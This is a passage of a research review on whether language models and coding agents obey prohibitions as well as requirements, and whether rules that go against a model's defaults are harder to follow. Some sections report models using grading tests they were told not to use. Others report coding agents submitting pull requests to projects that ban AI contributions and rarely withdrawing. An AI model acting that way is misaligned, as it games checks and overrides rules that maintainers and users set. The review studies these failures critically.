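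Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, provides much better evidence, though for prose rather than code. She asked 15 models for short texts satisfying between one and twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a list of words to include. The constraints were of 36 types, and fixed programs made all 369,753 checks. She used the same types for every length of constraint list, ordered them randomly, and confirmed that the constraints in longer lists weren't harder on average.

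The average pass rate for a single constraint in a list of $k$ was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added constraint cut it by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met any given one about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of texts. Crowding is therefore a real effect, at least in this setting, and comes on top of the simple arithmetic of longer lists.

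GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of all constraints. Its strict score stayed above 50% until the list reached seven constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7's did until six, but 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Some of these failures had little to do with the constraints, because reasoning models sometimes reached their output limit before finishing the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

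Prohibitions were among the constraints least affected by longer lists. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all list lengths. They included required words 98% and 80% of the time, and wrote an exact number of sentences 100% and 54% of the time. They obeyed a ban on a letter of the alphabet only about half the time, whether or not there were other constraints. According to Vasileva, constraints become harder to follow in a long list when the model has to keep track of something throughout the text, such as a running count, and avoiding one word takes little tracking.

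The 98% result is encouraging for bans on named functions, which resemble bans on words. But its significance depends on which words she banned. An essay on solar power can easily do without most words, so a ban on one of those is as easy to obey as a ban on `eval()` in a sorting task.

Vasileva also gave the models pairs of constraints that no text could satisfy together, to see which they would drop. Neither prohibitions nor requirements took priority overall. When a ban on digits clashed with a requirement about numbers, models kept the ban in 91% of cases and never met the requirement. When a ban on a letter clashed with a requirement to include a word containing it, they included the word in 73% of cases and never kept the ban.

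### How many of the constraints are prohibitions

None of the coding benchmarks reports a separate compliance rate for prohibitions, and for most of them the number of prohibitions is also unclear. The table lists the details available in their descriptions.

| Benchmark | Prohibitions | How the results are divided | Who wrote the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFE | 3 of its 13 sample constraints | by topic, difficulty and number of constraints | GPT-4o-mini, apart from those already in the tasks |
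| *IFEvalCode* | no count; examples include "no recursion" and "no abbreviation" | by programming language and number of constraints | six computer science graduates |
| *MultiCodeIF* | 1 of its 27 sample constraints | by topic and number of constraints | GPT-4-Turbo, from prepared lists |
| ARBench | a limit on packages in every task | by field and difficulty | people for 128 tasks, models for 172 |
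| MTAC-IFBench | no count; one category mixes required and forbidden words | by topic, turn and source of the instruction | Seed-2.0-Pro, from 190 examples collected by hand |
| ANCHOR | 49 of 2,836 constraints concern security and dangerous operations; others are scattered | by topic | a language model, using types found in developers' requests |

The sample constraints are only a rough guide to the full sets. Two of the three from CIFE do not ban a function. One requires the program to leave out any combination containing the number 7, which an ordinary test of the output could check, and the other forbids using extra memory.

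An overall score can hide a ban that usually fails. In the rule files that Zarzycki studied, prohibitions made up about one in six of the average project's directives, so a list of seven constraints might contain one. Suppose a model follows the six requirements 99% of the time and the ban only 40% of the time. Its partial score is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.99 + 0.40}{7} \approx 0.91,$$

which would put it among the strong models in CIFE even though it breaks the ban more often than not. Its strict score would be about 38%. The same two scores could also come from a model that always obeys the ban and struggles with one of the requirements, so neither score is evidence about prohibitions in particular.

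A benchmark may contain few against-default rules if a language model writes its constraints, because a model asked to invent sensible constraints may tend to describe the code it would have written anyway. For one CIFE task, a program to manage a shop's inventory over the web, three of the seven final constraints came from the original request and GPT-4o-mini supplied the other four. Those four required the program to return its results as JSON (a standard data format), accept JSON as input, use suitable status codes, and validate what users send. Most models would probably do the first three without being told. A language model writing constraints may also avoid bans. The prompt that Gunnu and colleagues used to rate constraints gives "Avoid using global variables" as its example of an irrelevant one.

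GPT-4o's results suggest how much this selection can matter. Its strict score was 65.6% on CIFE but only 36.2% on the Python questions in *IFEvalCode*. People wrote the *IFEvalCode* constraints, aimed to make them difficult, and discarded the easy questions. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and checkers, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Rerunning tasks with a rule withheld, as Huang and colleagues do in *Harness-IF*, would show which constraints require a model to write different code than it otherwise would.

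Zhu and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to what developers ask for because its constraint types were derived from real requests to coding agents. Five senior engineers also reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and rated 96% of them realistic. But realistic constraints aren't necessarily common, and a model selected the constraints for each task, so the benchmark's compliance rates may not match those developers see in their own projects.

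## Experiments that forbid a model's usual method

The mixed benchmarks rarely check whether a model would have used the forbidden thing without the ban. Other researchers have picked something models usually do and forbidden it.

### Replacing Python's own functions

Hajali and Budvytis ran an early experiment of this kind in *Function-constrained Program Synthesis* (2023). They wrote substitutes for 21 common Python functions and gave them new names, such as `get_length()` for `len()` and `sort_list()` for `sorted()`. In the prompt, they supplied the substitutes, told the model to use only those, and listed the originals as forbidden. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

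GPT-4 called at least one substitute in 92.1% of its solutions and a function from outside the supplied set in 42.7%, so at least a third of the solutions did both.

Hajali and Budvytis attribute the violations to how common the original functions are in Python code. Their set-up may also have raised the rate. The 42.7% covers any function they didn't supply, which may include some with no substitute, such as `range()`. Several substitutes also contain forbidden calls. `sort_list()` uses `list()` and `len()`, and the substitute for `str()` only calls `str()`, so the prompt that banned these functions also contained examples of their use.

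The restriction also made the code less reliable. GPT-4 solved 85.4% of the exercises without it and 73.9% with it, even though the researchers didn't count forbidden calls as errors. In the exercises that GPT-3.5 failed only under the restriction, they found logic errors but no syntax errors. One program, for example, sorted words alphabetically when the exercise asked for them to be sorted by length first.

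### One ban after another

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, devised a procedure called denial prompting, in which each new ban targets a technique the model has just used. They took 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and had GPT-4 solve each one. GPT-4 then listed the techniques in its answer, choosing from a fixed list that included for loops, recursion and sorting. The procedure picked one of these at random, added a ban on it to the problem, and repeated the process up to five times. If $T_t$ is the set of techniques in the answer at round $t$, and $C_{t-1}$ the set already banned, then

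$$\tau_t \in T_t \setminus C_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = C_{t-1} \cup \{\tau_t\},$$

where $\tau_t$ is the new ban. One problem, about pairing up numbers to make points on a plane, ended with bans on for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples.

Every ban therefore forbids something GPT-4 had done on the same problem. Lu and colleagues then gave the problems and their bans to several models, including GPT-4, whose results are shown below. The last column gives the compliance rate for a single ban that would produce the figure in the second column if violations were independent.

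| Bans | Obeyed every ban | Passed the tests | Did both | Implied rate per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 75.4% | 11.6% | 8.1% | 75% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 68% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 69% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 68% |

Strict compliance falls sharply as bans accumulate, but the implied compliance rate per ban barely changes after the second round. A model with a constant 70% chance of obeying each ban would show much the same decline, so there is little sign that additional bans make each one harder to obey. However, the later bans cover different techniques from the earlier ones, which could hide a small effect.

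Many of the programs that passed the tests used a forbidden technique. The share was about 30% with one ban, about half with two, and about 70% with three. These percentages are based on few programs, because GPT-4 solved only 16% of the problems even with nothing forbidden.

GPT-4 also checked the solutions. In a pilot it found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often it raised false alarms. Their ban on "sorting" is broader than a ban on `sorted()`, and a hand-written insertion sort would presumably violate it. Some of the longer lists of banned techniques may be nearly impossible to satisfy. Almost none of the human solutions they collected avoided more than three of the banned techniques, though the people who wrote them were under no such restriction.

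*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a new ban only if a model can still solve the task within a few attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer than 60% of the benchmark's tasks on its first try, but only some of the tasks use bans, and the score doesn't distinguish solutions that used a forbidden method from those with faulty code.

### Solving the familiar problem

A model can also fall back on a familiar answer when the goal of the task has changed. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 programming puzzles with the opposite goal, such as finding a minimum instead of a maximum. Reported accuracy fell from 90.0% to 15.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 95.0% to 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

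Those figures are nearly useless as a measure of obedience, because many of the tests still expected the original answers. One puzzle asked how many passengers were over 60, and the rewritten version asked how many were 60 or younger. For three passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the correct answer changed from 2 to 1, but the test still required 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model failed because they answered the new question, while Qwen2.5-Coder passed by answering the old one. Gemini's overall score of 42.6% is also higher than its scores on the easy, medium and hard puzzles (27.3%, 18.0% and 23.5%), which is impossible if it is an average of the three.

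The individual answers are more informative. In one rewritten puzzle, the task was to find the largest possible number of characters left over after splitting a string into dictionary words. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that found the smallest number, as the original required. In another case, it followed only half of the change. It was told to remove the smallest number from each row of a table and subtract the lowest of the removed numbers from a score. It subtracted the lowest, but still removed the largest number from each row, as in the original. These cases show that models sometimes solve a familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt, but not how often. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes similar lapses by reasoning models on altered maths problems and puzzles.

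### Tests that the model must not use

A prohibition can apply to information as well as to tools. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) showed five small or mid-sized models the tests used to grade their code and, in some conditions, told them not to use those tests to write it. The models attempted the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench Hard, a set of demanding Python problems. The table gives the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt.

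| Prompt | Average of five models | Phi-4 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 21.1% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| Task and all tests | 45.9% | 54.7% | 49.2% |
| Task and all tests, with the ban | 47.1% | 56.8% | 52.4% |
| Task and about half the tests | 36.4% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| Task and about half the tests, with the ban | 35.3% | 39.9% | 37.8% |

This violation can't be detected directly from the finished code, which doesn't show where an idea came from. But the ban made almost no difference to the models' scores, which should have dropped back to about 21% if the models had ignored the tests.

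With all the tests visible, the ban led four of the five models to write programs closer to those they wrote without seeing any tests. Phi-4's similarity to its code written without tests rose from 50 to 64 on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5-nano's hardly changed. The size of the change in the programs is harder to establish because the paper's line counts disagree. By one count, seeing the tests added about 22 lines to Phi-4's average program, and by another it added less than one.

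It is debatable whether the models could have obeyed. One task description mentioned "a given URL or local file". Models that saw only the description assumed an ordinary file path, but the tests used addresses beginning with `file://`. A model that had read the tests would know which interpretation was correct, so to comply it would have to write code it had reason to expect to fail, which a person would find hard too. A model can obey a ban on `sorted()` without doing this, since it can know about the function and not call it.

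Other adjustments look more like plain use of the tests. In one task, models changed their code to produce the exact error message that the tests expected. Ben Sghaier and colleagues often found such changes under the ban too. Copying from the tests sometimes made the code wrong. For example, OpenCoder copied an empty dictionary from one test as its fallback for missing data, which stopped its program from raising the error the task required. The researchers found these examples by reading more than 30 tasks picked for large differences between conditions, so the examples can't show how common each behaviour was. Larger models may also behave differently.

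### Rules that oppose the default, in newer models

Tang's April 2026 experiment is the most detailed on coding rules that oppose a model's defaults. It had 12 tasks in web interfaces, server software and Python tools. Each task came with six constraints, two of which Tang expected to oppose what models normally write. One such constraint banned `asyncio.Queue`, Python's standard queue for programs that handle several jobs at once. Another required a program to parse text with regular expressions alone, without Python's syntax-tree module.

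In each run, one model call produced a design, a second wrote the code, and a third audited it. The experiment covered seven combinations of models and three ways of writing the constraints, with 252 runs in total, of which 247 finished. After corrections to the scorer, 47 of the 1,482 checks failed. Compliance was 99.8% on the ordinary constraints and 90.5% on the ones meant to oppose the models' defaults.

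Two styling rules account for almost all of that gap of nine percentage points. Both required a web page's styles to be in CSS Modules, which are separate style files, rather than "inline" in the page's code. Models broke one rule in 17 of 21 runs and the other in 19 of 21. They broke the remaining 22 rules in the against-default group at most 10 times in total across about 450 checks, or roughly 2% of the time.

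Tang attributes all 36 of those styling failures to default bias, meaning that the models wrote inline styles out of habit. A conflict with the same task's single-file rule could also explain the failures on the first rule. Tang attributes only five further failures to this conflict, but it was present in every run of the task, and 17 plus 5 is more failures than there were runs. Models obeyed the single-file rule every time, and may well have given up the styling rule because they noticed that they couldn't properly follow both. The second styling task could have had the same problem, since Tang describes the whole benchmark as single-file code generation.

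Tang mainly asked whether the form of the constraints matters. The longest version used full sentences and averaged 428 characters per task, while the shortest used a line of tags and averaged 122. In the tags, `[!Y]NO_TW` stood for a ban on Tailwind, a popular styling tool. Overall compliance was 97.0% with the sentences and 97.2% with the tags, and the margin of error excludes a difference of more than about three points either way. For the against-default rules, compliance was 90.5% and 91.5%. Most rules had almost no failures and the two styling rules had many, so there was little room for any format to help. The result is good evidence that terse wording did no harm on these tasks.

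A smaller experiment removed the constraints from the coding stage, so the second model saw only the first model's design. With Claude Opus as the coder, compliance was 94.4% with or without the original constraints. With DeepSeek, it was 98.5% with them and 95.8% without, on only about a dozen programs per condition. In an earlier round, DeepSeek scored 33 points below Opus, but Tang discarded all 18 of its output files after finding that they were identical, even across different tasks. A design can apparently convey a constraint well enough for another model to follow it. It may also turn a ban into a positive plan, for example by replacing "no react-dnd" with a description of how to build drag-and-drop from the browser's own features.

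### Eight more constraints

Nearly all the failures in the first experiment involved styling, so Tang ran a follow-up on other kinds of code. It tested only Claude Opus, on four tasks with eight new rules, most of which banned standard tools. Each rule applied in nine runs.

| Rule | Alternative | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| No `logging` module | `print` | 0 of 9 |
| No Pydantic models (a data-checking library) | plain dictionaries | 0 of 9 |
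| No `async def` | ordinary functions | 0 of 9 |
| No `pathlib` | `os.path` | 0 of 9 |
| No `configparser`, `json` or `yaml` | parsing by hand | 0 of 9 |
| No plain dictionaries for storage | data classes | 0 of 9 |
| No f-strings | `.format` or `%` | 0 of 9 |
| No `urllib` | a raw network socket | 9 of 9 |

According to the paper's text, six of the eight rules had no failures, but its results table shows no failures for seven. The text leaves out the rule about plain dictionaries.

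The model broke only the `urllib` ban, and all nine times it did so by using `urllib.parse` to read the address. The breadth of the ban may have been the cause, but Tang also suggests that the model's habit of using the package may have been especially strong. The experiment did not test the instruction "no `urllib`, including `urllib.parse`", which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

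The seven clean results are encouraging, but nine runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 30% for any single rule. Tang also chose the rules by judging what the model would probably do, without running the tasks unrestricted, so some of the bans may have forbidden things the model would not have used anyway. The f-string result is the most convincing, because f-strings are so common in modern Python that a program of any length would very likely have contained one.

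*Don't Say It!* (2026) includes an unrestricted run in its experiments with the word game Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them and in 91.2% when it did, so most of the compliance came from the instruction.

### Whether requirements were easier

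From the failures in the main experiment, Tang infers that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban makes the model suppress a method it was about to use. The results don't support this well, because the against-default group mixes bans with requirements and many of its rules are both at once. In addition, no rule appears in both a positive and a negative version, and none of the three formats rewords a ban as a requirement.

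The first styling task even suggests the opposite. Its full-length prompt required CSS Modules and banned Tailwind. The 17 failures were programs with inline styles, so the models broke the requirement rather than the ban. The next rule in the same prompt required drag-and-drop to use the browser's own features and banned react-dnd, and the models broke it at most once in 21 runs. Both rules pair a requirement with a ban, so their wording can't explain why the models often broke the first and almost never broke the second, but the conflict over single-file output could.

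The follow-up is no better evidence for the inference, since models obeyed seven of its eight rules every time and nearly all of these were bans. Each ban came with an alternative, which helped the models comply. Tang also ran every experiment through Tencent's WorkBuddy coding assistant, which may add instructions to each prompt. Those instructions would affect all the conditions equally, but they could raise or lower overall compliance rates compared with the same models elsewhere.

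To test the inference, an experimenter would have to remove the single-file rule, then give models the same task with only the ban ("no inline styles"), with only the requirement ("put every style in a CSS Module"), and with neither.

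## Whether prohibitions are obeyed less often than requirements

Many people who write prompts share Tang's suspicion that models find "use X" easier to follow than "do not use Y". A help page from OpenAI recommends telling the model what to do instead of only listing what to avoid. *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices*, a repost of Anthropic's guide, advises, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do." Rewriting a prompt this way usually gives the model more information as well as changing the phrasing from negative to positive. The sample coding prompt in Anthropic's *claude 4 best practices* includes both a ban and an alternative, telling the model not to hard-code values and to implement the logic that solves the problem in general.

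Researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Gamage claims in the title of a paper that bans decay over long conversations while requirements persist. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers tell a coding agent what not to do and be wary of telling it what to do, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice.

### Failures counted by kind of rule

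Huang and colleagues have the most data on this question for coding agents. In their benchmark, Harness-IF, 12 models each worked through 60 multi-turn coding jobs three times. Each job came with 25 to 35 rules, spread as they would be for a deployed agent across the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's messages. In all, 256 rules were scored. The researchers grouped the failures by the content of the broken rule.

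| What the rule does | Verdicts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% |
| States a preference | 1,867 | 175 | 9.4% |

About 77% of all failures were failures to do something, which makes it look as if agents neglect requirements in particular. But the agents also faced more than three times as many requirements and minimums as bans and caps. Huang and colleagues separate exposure, the number of chances to fail, from propensity, the probability of failing at each chance:

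$$\text{failures} = \text{exposure} \times \text{propensity}.$$

Exposure differs by a factor of 3.2 between the first two rows, while propensity differs by a factor of only 1.1. A developer who reads through an agent's violations will therefore find mostly missed requirements, and this would be true even if the agent were somewhat worse at obeying bans.

The remaining difference, with bans followed three points more often, is too small to rely on. The bans and requirements concern different things, and a few unusually hard rules among the 256 could produce the whole gap. Placement may also contribute, since agents followed 73.6% of the rules in system prompts and 83.1% of those in tool descriptions. The researchers put each rule where it would plausibly appear, so bans and requirements may have been split differently between the two.

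The paper reports no separate figure for bans, even in its appendix. The second row of the table combines them with caps, such as a limit on file size. Elsewhere, the paper groups bans with plain requirements, which together have a compliance rate of 76.0%, and caps with minimums, which together have a rate of 79.4%. If caps fail about as often as numerical limits in general, bans alone probably also fail around 21% of the time, though this is a guess.

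The verdicts are also unreliable. GPT-5.2 made 86.8% of them. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases that both could decide, with a kappa of only 0.16. A judge slightly stricter about missing actions than about forbidden ones could easily create a three-point difference.

### Against-prior accuracy

The same benchmark has much stronger evidence that defaults matter. Its against-prior accuracy (AP-Acc) is the compliance rate on against-default rules alone:

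$$\text{AP-Acc} = \frac{\text{against-default rules followed}}{\text{against-default rules followed or broken}}.$$

Each verdict is counted separately, so a rule that applies in several runs counts several times. Ordinary accuracy is the same fraction calculated over all rules. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on both, with 85.9% overall and 78.6% on against-default rules. All 12 models did worse on the against-default rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, with an average of 5.8.

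Those gaps understate the effect, because ordinary accuracy already includes the against-default rules. Let $p$ be their share of the verdicts, $A$ the accuracy on them and $B$ the accuracy on all other rules. Then

$$\text{Acc} - A = pA + (1-p)B - A = (1-p)(B-A).$$

Against-default rules account for 52% of the verdicts, so a 5.8-point gap means that models followed them about 12 points less often than other rules.

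The result doesn't depend on the judge. On the 5,013 verdicts that fixed rules decided without one, the gap was 13.1 points. The effect is only moderately larger on these verdicts, although the gap makes it look more than twice as large. Only 19% of them concern against-default rules, and the formula gives a difference of about 16 points between the two groups.

The labels are less certain. Huang and colleagues reran the models with a rule withheld, and the reruns settled that rule's label only when at least five of the nine models behaved alike. Labels settled this way make up 44% of the against-default verdicts. Most of the rest depend on human judgement, and some have no recorded origin. For the rules with usable reruns, the gap was between 10.2 and 11.8 points, depending on how many models had to agree, so guesswork in the labels probably doesn't create the gap.

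Huang and colleagues describe two agents that wrote an extra documentation file despite an explicit ban, on a task that naturally invited explanation. That ban opposed a default, but the researchers don't report how often agents broke bans of this kind, or how often they broke requirements that opposed a default.

### One weak ban in long conversations

Defaults also explain Gamage's results better than the difference between bans and requirements does. Gamage gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a scripted debugging conversation, which ended with a request for a detailed incident report. Three were requirements: begin with "STATUS:", end with a fixed marker, and include the incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule. The table averages these results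 over conversations of 5 to 25 turns, in the runs without extra tool descriptions.

| Model | Three requirements | Five bans | Ban on bullet points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 99% | 82% | 41% |
| Nemotron 120B | 84% | 91% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79% | 85% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nemotron and Qwen obeyed the bans more often than the requirements on this count, though Gamage lists both among the models that do worse on bans. Gamage's main measure counts replies that meet all three requirements but break at least one of the five bans, so one frequently broken ban is enough to produce this result. That ban was nearly always the one on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% at turn 5 to 53% at turn 25, but it still avoided "however" every time then.

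Bullet points are nearly the default in incident reports, while the word "however" is easy to avoid. Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by pairing the ban on bullet points with a requirement to include the incident number, which was labelled equally hard. But an incident report would probably include its number anyway.

Gamage acknowledges one reason to expect a real difference between bans and requirements here. Each reply that includes the incident number leaves an example in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points leaves nothing so specific. The experiment can't separate this effect from the fading influence of the original rules. Copying also can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen left out the required closing marker in more than half of its replies.

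### Agents that would not withdraw

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports the most striking failures to obey a ban. Many open-source projects have rules about contributions made with AI. Some ban them, while others require contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a step such as approving the fix to a person. Yang and colleagues gave four agents a set of 106 issues from 49 repositories and asked for a fix and a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the project).

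The table shows the share of runs that complied. In the "rule quoted" runs, the exact rule was in AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. The "violation named" rows show compliance after the researchers told each agent which rule it had broken and let it try again.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | no help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
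| | rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | violation named | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose AI use | no help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | violation named | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the checks | no help | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | violation named | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand a step to a person | no help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
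| | violation named | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow rules that extend their work and resist rules that demand restraint. But the zeros in the "no help" rows are weak evidence about obedience, because the agents had hardly ever seen the rules. Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding repositories where the rule was already in a file that the agent loads automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations in those 347 runs, the agent never opened the file. The scores for requirements in these rows don't really measure obedience either. GPT-5.5 ran the checks 92% of the time with or without the rule in front of it, so it apparently would have run them anyway.

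The "rule quoted" runs are a better test. The agents refused in 3 of 116 runs when the ban was in a file that had already loaded. Naming the violation brought withdrawals to 13 of 117 runs. The paper's abstract states that agents never refuse under any condition, which is slightly too strong, but both counts are very low. The figures for handing over a step are much weaker evidence because each agent had only nine or ten runs. Zero successes in nine runs is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 34%.

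Even so, these results don't cleanly compare bans with requirements. The user had asked for a contribution, so obeying the ban meant giving up the task, while disclosing the use of AI takes one more sentence. In the corrected runs, the agent had already finished the fix and would have had to throw it away. The scoring also made the ban partly a requirement, because an agent complied only if it said that it was declining because of the project's policy. None of the 19 runs that GPT-5.3-Codex ended without a contribution counted as compliance, because the agent had failed to solve the issue or abandoned it. The rule about handing over a step isn't purely a ban either, since it requires the agent to stop and involve someone.

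A fairer comparison would use a requirement that also defeats the purpose of the task, such as "close this issue without fixing it", which agents might well ignore too.

### Removing rules one at a time

Zhang and colleagues asked which rules help an agent do its job. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 35 tasks that the agent solved on some attempts but not others. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues in which the agent's patch must pass the project's tests. They gave the agent 18 rules, then removed one rule at a time. Seven removals changed the pass rate by more than five points.

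| Rule removed | Kind | Change in tasks solved, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | ban | −7 |
| Do not install new dependencies | ban | −3 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | ban | −2 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | directive | +3 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | directive | +4 |
| Read the existing tests | directive | +5 |
| Follow the existing code style | directive | +5 |

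The three rules that seemed to help were all bans, and the four that seemed to do harm were all instructions to do something. The other 11 rules, including two more bans, made little difference.

If wording had no effect on whether a rule helps, the chance that the three helpful rules among these seven would be exactly the three bans is 1 in 35, or 0.029. But that figure depends on the five-point cut-off. A seven-point cut-off excludes the ban on modifying unrelated files and raises the chance to 1 in 15. A ten-point cut-off leaves only one ban and three directives, and the chance is 1 in 4. A test that uses the size of every change, with no cut-off, gives a p-value of about 0.13.

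These numbers are noisy. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on the same 35 tasks with no rules, its pass rate varied between 68.6% and 74.3% across sets of runs, a difference of two tasks, which is as large as the effect of the third ban. With all 18 rules, the agent passed 65.7% of tasks, no better than with none. In a separate test, the researchers added single rules to tasks that the agent normally solved. The ban on new dependencies, which had looked helpful in the removal test, was among the most harmful here, with failures on 4 of 17 tasks.

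Only the ban on refactoring has a sizeable effect. The list also contained a positive instruction with much the same meaning, "make minimal, targeted changes". Removing only the ban led to seven fewer successful tasks, compared with one fewer after removing only the positive version. This may be a hint that the ban was the more effective wording, but it may also be luck, since the ban's effect was the largest of 18 and wouldn't pass a strict correction for that many comparisons.

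The experiment measured whether the patches worked, but not whether the agent obeyed any of the rules. A directive like "read the existing tests" could lower the pass rate because the agent follows it and wastes effort. If so, the harm from directives would be evidence that agents obey them.

### The same rule worded both ways

The most direct test is to word the same rule as a prohibition and as a requirement, keeping everything else the same, but this is difficult for bans on functions. "Write an insertion sort" specifies a method, which "Do not use sorted() or list.sort()" leaves to the model. If models do better with the requirement, the extra information may be the reason. A double negative avoids this problem, but few people would write one in a real prompt.

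In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of one rule. The rule required a marker comment, `# @tracked`, directly under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They put one wording at a time at the end of the rule file in 86 tasks from 10 repositories. The direct wording began "Add the comment", and the prohibitive one said never to add or modify a function without it. A third added a reason to the direct instruction, and a fourth began with "if". The table gives the average share of runs in which every relevant function had the comment.

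| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5 dropped from 71.6% to 17.3%. No model would write `# @tracked` unprompted, so all four versions depart equally from the default, and the difference must come from the wording. For Opus 5, the seven-point difference between the direct and prohibitive versions isn't statistically significant. The two open models stayed below 21% with every wording, perhaps because of the agent software they ran in.

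It is much less clear that the negative wording caused the lower compliance. Adding a reason to the direct instruction lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points without introducing any negation. The conditional version contains no negation either, and Opus 5 followed it less often than the prohibitive one. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, and the prohibitive one is awkward. An agent can obey it without adding a comment only by leaving every function alone, so in substance it is still a requirement to add one.

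Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tried many more sentences, on short written answers instead of code. They asked models 100 questions and required an exact number of words in each answer. In the main analysis, 11 models complied as follows:

| Wording (N is the number of words) | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
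| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |

Models followed the plain negative versions about ten points less often than the positive one. The last sentence is also negative, but models followed it as often as the positive version. It contains the phrase "using exactly N words" intact.

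Zhan and colleagues then varied the positive sentence. Across nine models, the original scored 54.9%, a longer positive version scored 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end scored 36.7%. The "avoid" version scored 33.8%. Moving the number to the end of the positive sentence therefore lowered the score almost as much as telling the model what to avoid. Wording affected scores in a different direction on a rule about the structure of JSON output, which is closer to code.

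Given these results, it is risky to attribute a difference between one ban and one requirement to the word "not". A researcher would need to test several natural sentences of each kind, of similar length and with the important words in similar places. Neither experiment did this for a ban on a piece of code.

### Reconciling the results

Whether a rule conflicts with a model's default behaviour explains more of these results than whether it is worded as a ban. In Harness-IF, such a conflict lowered compliance by about 12 points, while bans were followed three points more often than requirements. Conflict with defaults also explains why Gamage's models broke one ban and kept most of the others. Compliance seems to depend heavily on the particular rule in real projects too. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed 54% of the checked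 instructions in every relevant commit and 37% in none, though the study doesn't separate bans from requirements. Because compliance varies so much from rule to rule, the result of comparing a few bans with a few requirements depends mostly on which ones the researcher picks.

How much a ban interferes with the task also matters. The bans in Zhang and colleagues' list are mostly inaction bans that limit the scope of a bug fix. The ban on AI contributions is also an inaction ban, but obeying it means failing the user. A substitution ban such as "do not use sorted()" falls between these because the model can still finish the task but has to write more code. Harness-IF doesn't report substitution bans separately. If most of its bans were easy to obey, like one against leaving cache files behind, its 20.8% failure rate probably understates how often models break bans on built-in functions.

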